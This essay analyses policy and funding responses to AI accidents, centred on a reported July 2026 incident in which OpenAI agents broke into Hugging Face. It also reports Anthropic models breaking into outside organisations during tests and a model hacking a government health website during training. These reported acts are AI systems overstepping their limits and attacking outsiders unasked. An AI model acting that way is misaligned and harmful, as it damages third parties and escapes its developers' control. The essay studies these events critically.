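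They also doubt that AI developers could learn much technically from an accident. After the Apollo 1 fire killed three astronauts in 1967, NASA's engineers knew the spacecraft well enough to identify the likely causes and redesign it. When an AI model behaves in a way nobody wanted, companies usually retrain it until the behaviour becomes rare, without finding out exactly what caused it.

Others see accidents mainly as a source of evidence. Aviation investigators have made flying safer by reconstructing crashes in detail, and an AI accident would give researchers a real failure that they could try to reproduce in the laboratory. Investigators of Three Mile Island found faults in displays, training and communication between companies, and an AI company could correct faults of that kind without fully understanding its model. But such repairs would not explain why a model pursued a harmful goal.

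### Preparing for an accident, or acting without one

Holly Elmore, who founded the campaign group PauseAI US, objects to hoping for an accident because preventing disasters is the purpose of AI safety. She also thinks an accident would change few minds unless campaigners had already explained the danger.

Elmore imagines an AI system that runs equipment in intensive care units and kills several thousand patients to save money and reduce suffering. One hospital blames a power cut, another a faulty software update, and a family suspects murder. By the time investigators discover the cause, most people have settled on another explanation or lost interest. ChatGPT did change her own life. She left her job and started the campaign within months, but she had already thought for years about what it would mean if a computer could talk like a person.

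Elmore's example may exaggerate how much delay matters. The Kemeny Commission took about seven months to report on Three Mile Island, and regulators and companies still acted on its findings. But everyone knew from the first day that a reactor had failed. An AI accident that looked like an ordinary equipment fault would be more like the one in her example.

A related proposal is to draft measures before an accident and decide which events should trigger them, so that officials have less opportunity to panic or make excuses when one happens. Its supporters think small accidents are now more likely than early writers on AI assumed. Current models are very good at some tasks and poor at others, so one might attempt something harmful and fail. Companies also replace their models often, which could give a model a reason to act before it is strong enough to succeed.

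Plans drafted in advance often get used, as in the historical cases, but a ready plan may not be a suitable one. Soares and Yudkowsky point out that some American officials wanted to overthrow Iraq's government before September 11 and used the attacks to justify it, although Iraq had not carried them out. They think politicians could similarly use a minor AI accident to ban superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, but only if those politicians had prepared beforehand.

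In August 2026, after the Hugging Face incident, another writer argued that nobody needs to wait for a disaster. Concern about AI had been growing for years, and especially fast since the start of 2026. Job losses might increase the pressure to slow AI down, and public statements or accidents that hurt nobody could get people's attention. Politicians would also have a personal reason to act, because an AI catastrophe could kill them too. The writer compared AI with nuclear weapons, which governments took seriously before anyone had exploded one.

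ChatGPT led Britain to spend £100 million even though no disaster had occurred, which supports part of this argument. The comparison with nuclear weapons is less reassuring, because the United States and Britain understood what an atomic bomb could do before they had one and responded by building it. American and Soviet proposals for disarmament failed in 1946, and an arms race followed. Understanding a danger can lead governments to compete for the technology instead of restraining it.

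### When accidents have led to international agreements

Limits on AI in one country would have less effect if developers could move elsewhere, so writers have also looked at when past accidents led to international agreements. Five conditions seem to help: an organisation that can bring governments together, a clear cause, harm that crosses borders, similar interests among governments, and a solution that is ready to use.

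| Event | Harm across borders | Existing organisation | Cause | Agreement that followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three Mile Island, 1979 | None | International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) | Clear | None |
| Discovery of the ozone hole, 1985 | Yes | UN Environment Programme | Fairly clear by 1987 | Montreal Protocol, 1987 |
| Chernobyl, 1986 | Yes | IAEA | Clear | Two binding conventions within five months |
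| Fukushima, 2011 | Little | IAEA | Clear | A voluntary action plan |
| COVID-19, 2020 | Yes | World Health Organization | Disputed | Pandemic Agreement, 2025, without direct enforcement |

Chernobyl met most of the conditions. Fallout reached several countries, and the Soviet Union already belonged to the IAEA, whose staff could draft technical treaties quickly. The conventions required countries to report accidents that might affect others and made it easier to ask for help, but they did not restrict nuclear power. The Montreal Protocol did limit chemicals that damage the ozone layer, and agreement became easier once the chemical company DuPont expected to profit from substitutes.

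An AI accident would probably meet fewer conditions. Its cause might be hard to establish, the United States and China are competing to lead in AI, and no international organisation has the technical knowledge and authority in AI that the IAEA had in nuclear safety.

Five famous cases cannot show which conditions are necessary. Knowing that governments signed a treaty also makes it easy to conclude that their interests were aligned. A treaty is only one possible response. Three Mile Island, for example, changed nuclear safety research in the United States without producing any international agreement.

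### Predictions that events could confirm or refute

Few of these arguments included dates or thresholds, and without them almost any outcome can seem to fit. The table sets a two-year limit after an accident, which leaves time for new laws and grants. The first prediction applies only to a major disaster, so a small accident could not refute it.

| Prediction | Evidence for it | Evidence against it |
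|---|---|---|
| A major disaster blamed on one laboratory will sharply curtail AI research. | A government stops or severely limits advanced AI work at several companies for at least a year. | Other companies train more powerful models within a year. |
| Governments will respond weakly even to a clear accident. | No major government passes binding limits on the riskiest AI work within two years. | At least one does, and enforces them. |
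| Companies and officials will treat the accident as misuse or poor security. | Most new research money goes to cyber defence and access controls. | Much of it goes to finding out why AI systems pursue harmful goals. |
| Developers will suppress the harmful behaviour without explaining it. | The company retrains the model but publishes no tested account of the cause. | Outside researchers reproduce the failure and confirm an explanation. |
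| Careful developers will slow down most. | Companies with the strictest safety testing pause longer than their rivals. | New rules or pauses affect all leading companies about equally. |
| The response will depend on earlier preparation. | Most measures that pass existed as drafts before the accident. | Most are new, or prepared drafts fail. |
| No disaster is necessary. | A major government passes binding limits on advanced AI before any accident kills many people. | Such limits appear only after many deaths. |
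| An accident confined to one country will not produce a treaty. | Governments agree only on voluntary measures. | They sign a binding agreement within two years. |

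## What changed in AI safety research after the Hugging Face incident of July 2026

On July 21, 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its agents, AI systems that carry out long tasks with little supervision, had broken into Hugging Face. OpenAI brought in two outside groups, Redwood Research and METR, to investigate. METR reported in August that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had taken part. Anthropic then disclosed that its own models had broken into outside organisations during tests. According to The Straits Times' *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*, it emerged in September that another OpenAI model had hacked an Australian government health statistics website during training.

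By early December, governments had promised several hundred million pounds and dollars for AI security. Most of the British money was for defence against hackers and disease, and Congress had not passed a budget for the new fiscal year.

### Money before and after the break-in

The table lists the main sums of 2026. "Pledged" means that a government, company or donor has promised the money, and "proposed" means that somebody still has to approve it. Only the Alignment Project had clearly begun handing out grants.

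| Date in 2026 | Purpose | Amount | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 20 | Alignment Project, run by AISI | £27 million | Pledged; first grants awarded |
| By June 16 | White House request for CAISI | $28 million for fiscal 2027 | Proposed |
| June 25 | House committee vote on CAISI | $20 million a year | Proposed |
| July 6 | Resolution, an institute | $160 million | Pledged |
| **July 11–13** | **Break-in at Hugging Face** | | |
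| July 22 | US programme for AI in science | $5 billion | Pledged from existing budgets |
| September | LawZero, a safety research non-profit | C$300 million | Pledged |
| October | Computing from Nvidia | $50 million a year | Pledged |
| October 28 | AI security in the UK Budget | £415 million | Pledged |
| October 28 | UK unit for incidents involving agents | £40 million | Pledged |

AISI started the Alignment Project in 2025 to fund alignment research outside the institute. By February 2026 the project had £27 million, including £5.6 million from OpenAI and further support from Microsoft, Anthropic and others. The first grants went to 60 projects in eight countries, according to the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's international coalition to safeguard AI development*. If all the money went to those projects, the average grant would be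 £450,000. The government had already said in February that a second round would open in the summer, so that round was not a response to the July incident.

Resolution reportedly announced its $160 million five days before the break-in began. Because both happened in July, someone counting safety funding by month could easily mistake the money for a response to the incident.

After July, LawZero received the largest sum clearly intended to make AI systems safer. Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist and Turing Award winner, founded it in June 2025. Its researchers are building "Scientist AI", a system meant to monitor and restrain AI agents. The Canadian and German governments will pay for more researchers, an office in Berlin and computers in Canada, according to BetaKit, a Canadian technology news site.

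Bengio said "recent events" had shown the importance of safety, but he may have meant the break-in or several other events that summer. He had started LawZero a year earlier because he was worried about deception and self-preservation in AI models. Two governments probably also needed more than two months to agree on a grant of this size. Canada's AI minister presented the money partly as a way to strengthen the country's AI industry, so safety was not the only motive.

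Nvidia, the chip company, reportedly pledged its computing in October. Free computing lets researchers run larger experiments, but it cannot pay their salaries.

Donations made before the incident had already paid for part of the investigation. Stan (2026) reported in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* that Redwood Research runs on a $36 million grant from Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy. OpenAI could therefore call on experienced outsiders within weeks, whereas the NRC had to create its human-factors staff almost from nothing after Three Mile Island.

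### The British Budget

The British government announced its AI measures on October 24, four days before the Budget. *Budget Bytes* (2026), a summary by the technology industry's trade association, techUK, lists £415 million for AI security.

| Programme | Amount | Share of list |
|---|---|---|
| National AI Biosecurity Initiative | £165 million | 40% |
| AISI | £120 million | 29% |
| National Exposure and Real-Time Vulnerability Centre | £70 million | 17% |
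| National Cyber Shield | £60 million | 14% |

Biosecurity gets more funding than AISI, although the summer's incidents were all computer break-ins. HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026) describes a £100 million laboratory that will use AI to detect and track biological threats. Another £65 million will pay for disease surveillance and medical countermeasures. The two cyber programmes will use AI to defend important computer systems and find weaknesses in them.

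On the British list, 71% of the money will pay people to use AI against germs and hackers. Such work could limit the damage if an AI system helped someone make a biological weapon, or if agents attacked a hospital's computers, but it would not explain why OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face. The list so far fits a prediction, made before July, that officials would treat an AI accident as a matter of misuse or poor security.

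Any funding for alignment research would most likely come from AISI's £120 million. The Treasury says AISI will use the money for testing and research on what AI systems can do, and for technical standards, but gives no figure for alignment. Testing can show that a model behaves dangerously, while alignment research, which overlaps with testing, tries to find out why and how to change that behaviour.

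If AISI used part of the new £120 million to repeat the Alignment Project at its February size, alignment would receive £27 million, or 6.5% of the £415 million. Alignment's share could reach at most 29%, if AISI spent nothing on testing or standards. The Treasury did not say how long the £120 million has to last, so the yearly amount is unclear. It would be £40 million a year over three years, or £24 million a year over five.

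The Budget also included £40 million for a National Agentic Security Unit, which will investigate and respond to incidents with rogue agents, according to Professional Security (2026), a British trade magazine. Of the Budget's measures, this one most resembles a direct response to the summer's events. It does not appear in the Treasury's earlier announcement or in techUK's list. Adding it raises the total to £455 million and lowers AISI's share to 26%.

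The unit could help researchers if it publishes what it finds. Alignment researchers have had few detailed records of real failures to study, and its investigators could compare incidents at different companies. But a unit that mainly works to contain emergencies and keeps its reports secret would add little to research. The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations faced the same trade-off with its private inspection reports.

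OpenAI and Anthropic will give the new biosecurity laboratory up to £200 million in credits to use their models, twice the government's cash contribution. The credits will probably cost the companies less than their face value. Relying on them will make the laboratory dependent on two companies whose models were involved in the summer's incidents, although it will study disease and not those models.

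Some relevant funding is not on the security list. The government increased funding for a scheme that buys new technology from British companies, partly for AI security and assurance (checking that a system does what its maker claims). techUK complained that the government's plan for independent assurance had no dedicated budget.

The AI Economics Institute will also receive another £23 million over three years to study how AI affects jobs, productivity and living standards. Ministers linked this work to workers' fears of losing their jobs. Those fears had little to do with the Hugging Face incident, so the funding is weak evidence that the break-in broadened AI safety research.

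### What Congress had approved by December

Congress usually funds a programme in two steps. An authorising law sets out what an agency may do and often how much it may receive, but a separate appropriations law must provide the money.

CAISI received $10 million in fiscal 2026, as in each of the two previous years. On June 25, the House science committee voted unanimously for a bill that would authorise $20 million a year from 2027 to 2032. The bill would also rename the office the Center for AI Security and Innovation, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). Its sponsor, the California Republican Jay Obernolte, considered $20 million too little. He proposed an amendment for $100 million, then withdrew it because nobody yet knew how much the office would need.

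On July 22, the day after OpenAI's disclosure, Obernolte told a hearing that the break-in "just underscores the urgency of CAISI's mission". He said the office would need closer to $100 million a year (FedScoop, *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*). The incident gave him a new argument for a figure he had proposed a month earlier, much as Sputnik gave Isidor Rabi a new argument for training that scientists already wanted.

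The White House had also asked for more money for CAISI before the break-in. *NIST Budget Update* (Gates and Szakal, 2026), a presentation given on June 16, described a plan to raise CAISI's budget from $11 million to $28 million. It did not explain why the $11 million differs from the $10 million that Congress provided. The main aims were to speed up the development of American AI, encourage other countries to adopt it, and test models for cyber, chemical and biological threats. CAISI would also examine Chinese models.

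The same request would cut the laboratory programmes of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), CAISI's parent agency, from $843.9 million to $729.2 million. If Congress approved the request, CAISI would expand while researchers elsewhere at NIST lost funding. The break-in could not have caused this shift, because the administration had already planned it.

By the end of November, none of the 12 annual spending bills for fiscal 2027 had become law, according to IBTimes UK's *Congress Faces Dec 11 Shutdown Deadline*. The House had passed three and the Senate none. The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies, 2027* summarises the draft bill that covers CAISI's department, but the bill provides no money unless it becomes law.

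The government was instead running on a temporary funding measure that President Trump had signed on September 2 and that would expire on December 11. Such measures generally continue the previous year's funding. At $10 million a year, CAISI would have had about $2 million for the 72 days from October 1 through December 11.

Lawmakers expected another extension. *December deadline to avoid US government shutdown looms* (Trapnell, 2026) reported that the White House had suggested one until March 31. That would keep CAISI at roughly its old budget for half of the fiscal year. An extension can include exceptions for particular programmes, and the White House publicly sought them for programmes including missile defence, submarines and fighting wildfires.

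Congress had approved no full-year increase for CAISI by early December. This is slow compared with Britain, but it is too early to conclude that the incident had no effect on American funding. NIAID's biodefence budget did not exceed $1 billion until the second fiscal year after the anthrax letters.

The $5 billion for AI in science came up at the same hearing where Obernolte spoke about the break-in. Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, said the money would come from the National Science Foundation, NASA and other agencies. The White House said the money would pay for research awards, data and facilities (Kovac, 2026, *U.S. pledges $5 billion to boost AI in government-backed scientific research*).

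The pledge is 500 times CAISI's yearly budget. The comparison is rough, since Kratsios did not say over how many years agencies would spend the money, and using AI to study proteins or galaxies is different work from testing AI models. The programme builds on the Genesis Mission, a White House plan from November 2025, so it was not a response to the break-in. Kratsios expected total federal spending on science to fall in 2027, so researchers in other subjects may lose some of what the programme gains.

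More money would not solve all of CAISI's problems. Its British counterpart, AISI, has almost six times CAISI's funding and more than three times its staff, according to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*. But neither AI companies nor other parts of the US government have to follow CAISI's advice. In April 2026 the White House removed CAISI's new head, a former Anthropic researcher, after four days. In June the administration stopped the office from publishing its assessments of models. If those limits remain, a larger staff might run better tests whose results few people outside government see.

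### Who moved, and to what

We do not know how many researchers changed subject because of the incident. The clearest reported move was inside a company, Anthropic, which is said to have transferred about 150 engineers to security, reliability and privacy. Employers can reassign staff within days, as some did during the pandemic.

Engineers who protect an AI company's computers can prevent some accidents, for example by making it harder for an agent under test to reach the internet. But most of them would be using skills they already had, so their transfer is a small pivot at most. We also can't infer from it whether more people were studying why agents try to break out.

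Governments would have had more trouble recruiting such experts. Kratsios told the July hearing that CAISI struggles to hire people who can earn far more in industry, and suggested temporary postings. A larger budget might therefore raise salaries or draw staff from other safety organisations without adding many researchers to the field. Training new specialists would take years, as it did after Sputnik.

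By December, counts of papers could not show whether the incident had changed AI safety research. Researchers can post a paper online within weeks, but work begun in August would often still be unfinished, and many of the autumn's papers must have been started before July. Any increase could also come partly from researchers relabelling work they already did, for example in software security.

No established count separates relabelling from real changes of subject. A useful one would include at least three measurements, all compared with the same months in earlier years:

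- The number of applicants to training programmes in AI safety, and how many had previously worked in another subject.
- The share of grant calls and successful proposals that deal with the control of agents.
- How far the authors of new AI safety papers had moved from the journals they used to cite.

The Alignment Project's two rounds could provide some of this information. Most first-round applicants wrote their proposals before February, and AISI had planned the second round before the break-in. If both rounds had similar rules and publicity, a rise in proposals about agents would be better evidence of a change in interest than a rise in the total number of proposals. But companies were also releasing more capable agents during those months, which alone would have attracted researchers.

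### Elections and a new caucus

In the midterm elections on November 3, Democrats won both houses of Congress, with at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites an NBC exit poll in which more than half of voters said AI and data centres had strongly influenced their vote.

The poll combined two issues that voters may have seen differently. Many people object to data centres because they use electricity and water, and someone who voted against one nearby may never have heard of Hugging Face. Lawmakers had also been arguing about data centres before July. At the June committee meeting, a Democrat said that Republicans had threatened to withdraw a bill on data centres' energy and water use if she tried to add a study of the centres' effects on nearby communities.

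AI companies and their investors were already funding political groups on both sides of the fight over AI regulation months before the break-in. In August 2025, the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, backed Leading the Future, a campaign group that opposes strict state rules on AI and started with more than $100 million. In February 2026, Anthropic gave $20 million to a group that supports candidates who favour AI safeguards.

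The incident's influence is easier to see in the AI Safety and Innovation Caucus, a new informal group of House members with no power to pass laws or spend money. Two Democrats and a Republican lead it, and more than two dozen members had joined by the end of November. When an AI system malfunctions or is compromised, the members plan to call on contacts in industry, government and the intelligence agencies, assess the cause and advise Congress.

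This is a plan for the kind of event that happened in July. The computer emergency team set up after the 1988 Morris worm had a similar purpose, but it employed technical staff, whereas the caucus will depend on what companies and agencies choose to tell it.

Some proposed laws also became stricter. In June, the House committee had approved a voluntary programme to track faults in AI systems. By November, Leadership Now Project, an organisation of business leaders, wanted a law that would require companies to report incidents and let the government block the release of a catastrophically risky model. Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, was meanwhile rewriting a bill she had drafted with Obernolte. Her new version would require more incident reports, and would also require disclosures and audits when companies use AI to build new AI with little human involvement.

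The bill's treatment of state laws also changed. The June draft, led by Obernolte and Trahan, would have overridden many state AI laws, while the new version would override only those less strict than the federal rules. Obernolte had not agreed to the changes. The election is probably enough to explain them, because Trahan's party was about to take control of both houses and needed to make fewer concessions.

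None of these steps had produced a binding law by the end of November, and the next Congress may have other priorities in technology policy. Hakeem Jeffries, the likely next Speaker of the House, had left open the possibility of a special committee on AI, but some incoming committee leaders opposed it because it would take some of their authority. Democrats had also promised to investigate Nvidia's chip sales to China, and that investigation could take up much of the attention lawmakers would otherwise give to safety incidents.

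### Other explanations for the money

Funding for AI safety was already growing before July. The Alignment Project was making grants, the White House wanted to more than double CAISI's budget, and Resolution had announced its $160 million.

CAISI's budget shows why this prior trend matters. If Congress eventually raises it from $10 million in 2026 to $28 million, the increase would look like a response to the break-in, but the White House had already requested $28 million in June. If Congress gives it $100 million, that would be $72 million more than the White House requested, but Obernolte's amendment shows that someone in Congress wanted the larger sum before any agent attacked Hugging Face. The incident might explain only the additional votes for his proposal.

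AI safety research may soon have a much larger source of funding. Alexander Berger, who runs Coefficient Giving, expects shareholders in AI companies to add about $40 billion a year to American philanthropy, across all causes, if OpenAI and Anthropic go public. If donors gave 1% of that to AI safety, the field would receive $400 million a year, five times what its three main funders gave in 2023.

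Such a rise would probably have happened without the break-in, because many employees of these companies already cared about AI safety. Organisations may also start hiring before the money arrives. An analyst who compares 2025 with 2028 could therefore find a large increase and give the incident far too much credit for it.

Stan points out that independent scrutiny of AI companies increasingly depends on what those companies are worth. An accident might therefore persuade donors that safety research is urgent, but a very damaging one would reduce the value of the shares that fund their donations. The field had already lost a large donor when FTX failed, and gene therapists faced a related problem after Jesse Gelsinger's death.

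Public warnings by researchers are harder to separate from the incident. In September the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and warned that AI could kill all humans. BetaKit reported that several researchers from large AI developers had recently made similar claims, and that these had drawn attention to LawZero's work. Bengio founded LawZero before these warnings, and negotiations over its grant had probably begun before them too, but the warnings may have affected how ministers and journalists presented the grant.

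The break-in and the other incidents of July and August may also have made some researchers more willing to give their warnings. If so, part of the warnings' influence is due to the incidents. Only those researchers could say how much the incidents mattered to them.

On October 22, governments and companies around the world shut down websites to protect them after AI models found critical flaws in PHP, a programming language that many websites use. Two days later, the British government announced its AI package of four programmes worth £415 million. Officials could hardly have designed it in two days, so most of it must already have been ready. The emergency may still have made ministers more confident that the public would support it.

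The flaws also suggested a need for a different kind of research. The July incident, in which agents attacked a company that nobody had asked them to attack, raises questions about how developers control their systems. In October, the main danger was that human hackers would exploit the flaws AI models had found. Faster repairs and better cyber defences help with that danger even if every AI system does exactly what its users want. The British Budget's emphasis on cyber defence therefore fits the October emergency at least as well as the July break-in, although the order of events makes general concern about AI-assisted hacking the more likely cause.

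Comparing funding across topics would help to separate these causes. If the break-in mattered most, funding for controlling and monitoring agents should rise faster after July than funding for other AI safety work. New wealth from share sales would probably raise funding for many topics at once. By December, Britain's agent unit and LawZero's grant fit the first pattern, but the biosecurity laboratory did not.

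### Was it a warning shot?

Some years before the incident, the AI researcher Leo Gao posted the question *Will there be a warning shot before October 20, 2026?* on a play-money forecasting site. It would resolve as "yes" if a single event caused several major AI organisations to change direction sharply and put substantially more effort into alignment. Forecasters gave this a 16% chance in a copy of the question from April 2025 and 18% in December 2025.

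Those copies predate the break-in, so they do not show how Gao resolved the question. His criteria do show what a "yes" would have required:

- At least two of the organisations that changed course had to come from a list of OpenAI, DeepMind, Meta AI Research, Google, Microsoft and the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence. Elsewhere the question mentions "more than 2" laboratories, so the minimum number is ambiguous.
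- One event had to cause the change. A gradual shift after several smaller events would not count.
- The organisations had to take alignment much more seriously, and show it through an announcement or through the research they published.

A "yes" required at least two listed organisations to change course because of the same event. OpenAI had the most obvious reason to do so. Anthropic was not on the list, so its transfer of engineers could not count. Gao might also not have accepted the transfer as alignment, since the engineers moved to security, reliability and privacy. OpenAI and Microsoft gave their support to the Alignment Project in February, before the incident, so it was not a response to it.

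The single-cause requirement is especially hard to meet because OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed several incidents between July and September, and a company that changed its priorities in that period might have been reacting to all of them. The deadline also excluded the PHP emergency by two days and the British Budget by eight.

Gao's question, like the definition that AI Impacts collected, combines the event with the response to it. If no company on the list sharply changed its research, the answer would be "no", even if the break-in gave researchers strong evidence that agents may attack outsiders without instructions.
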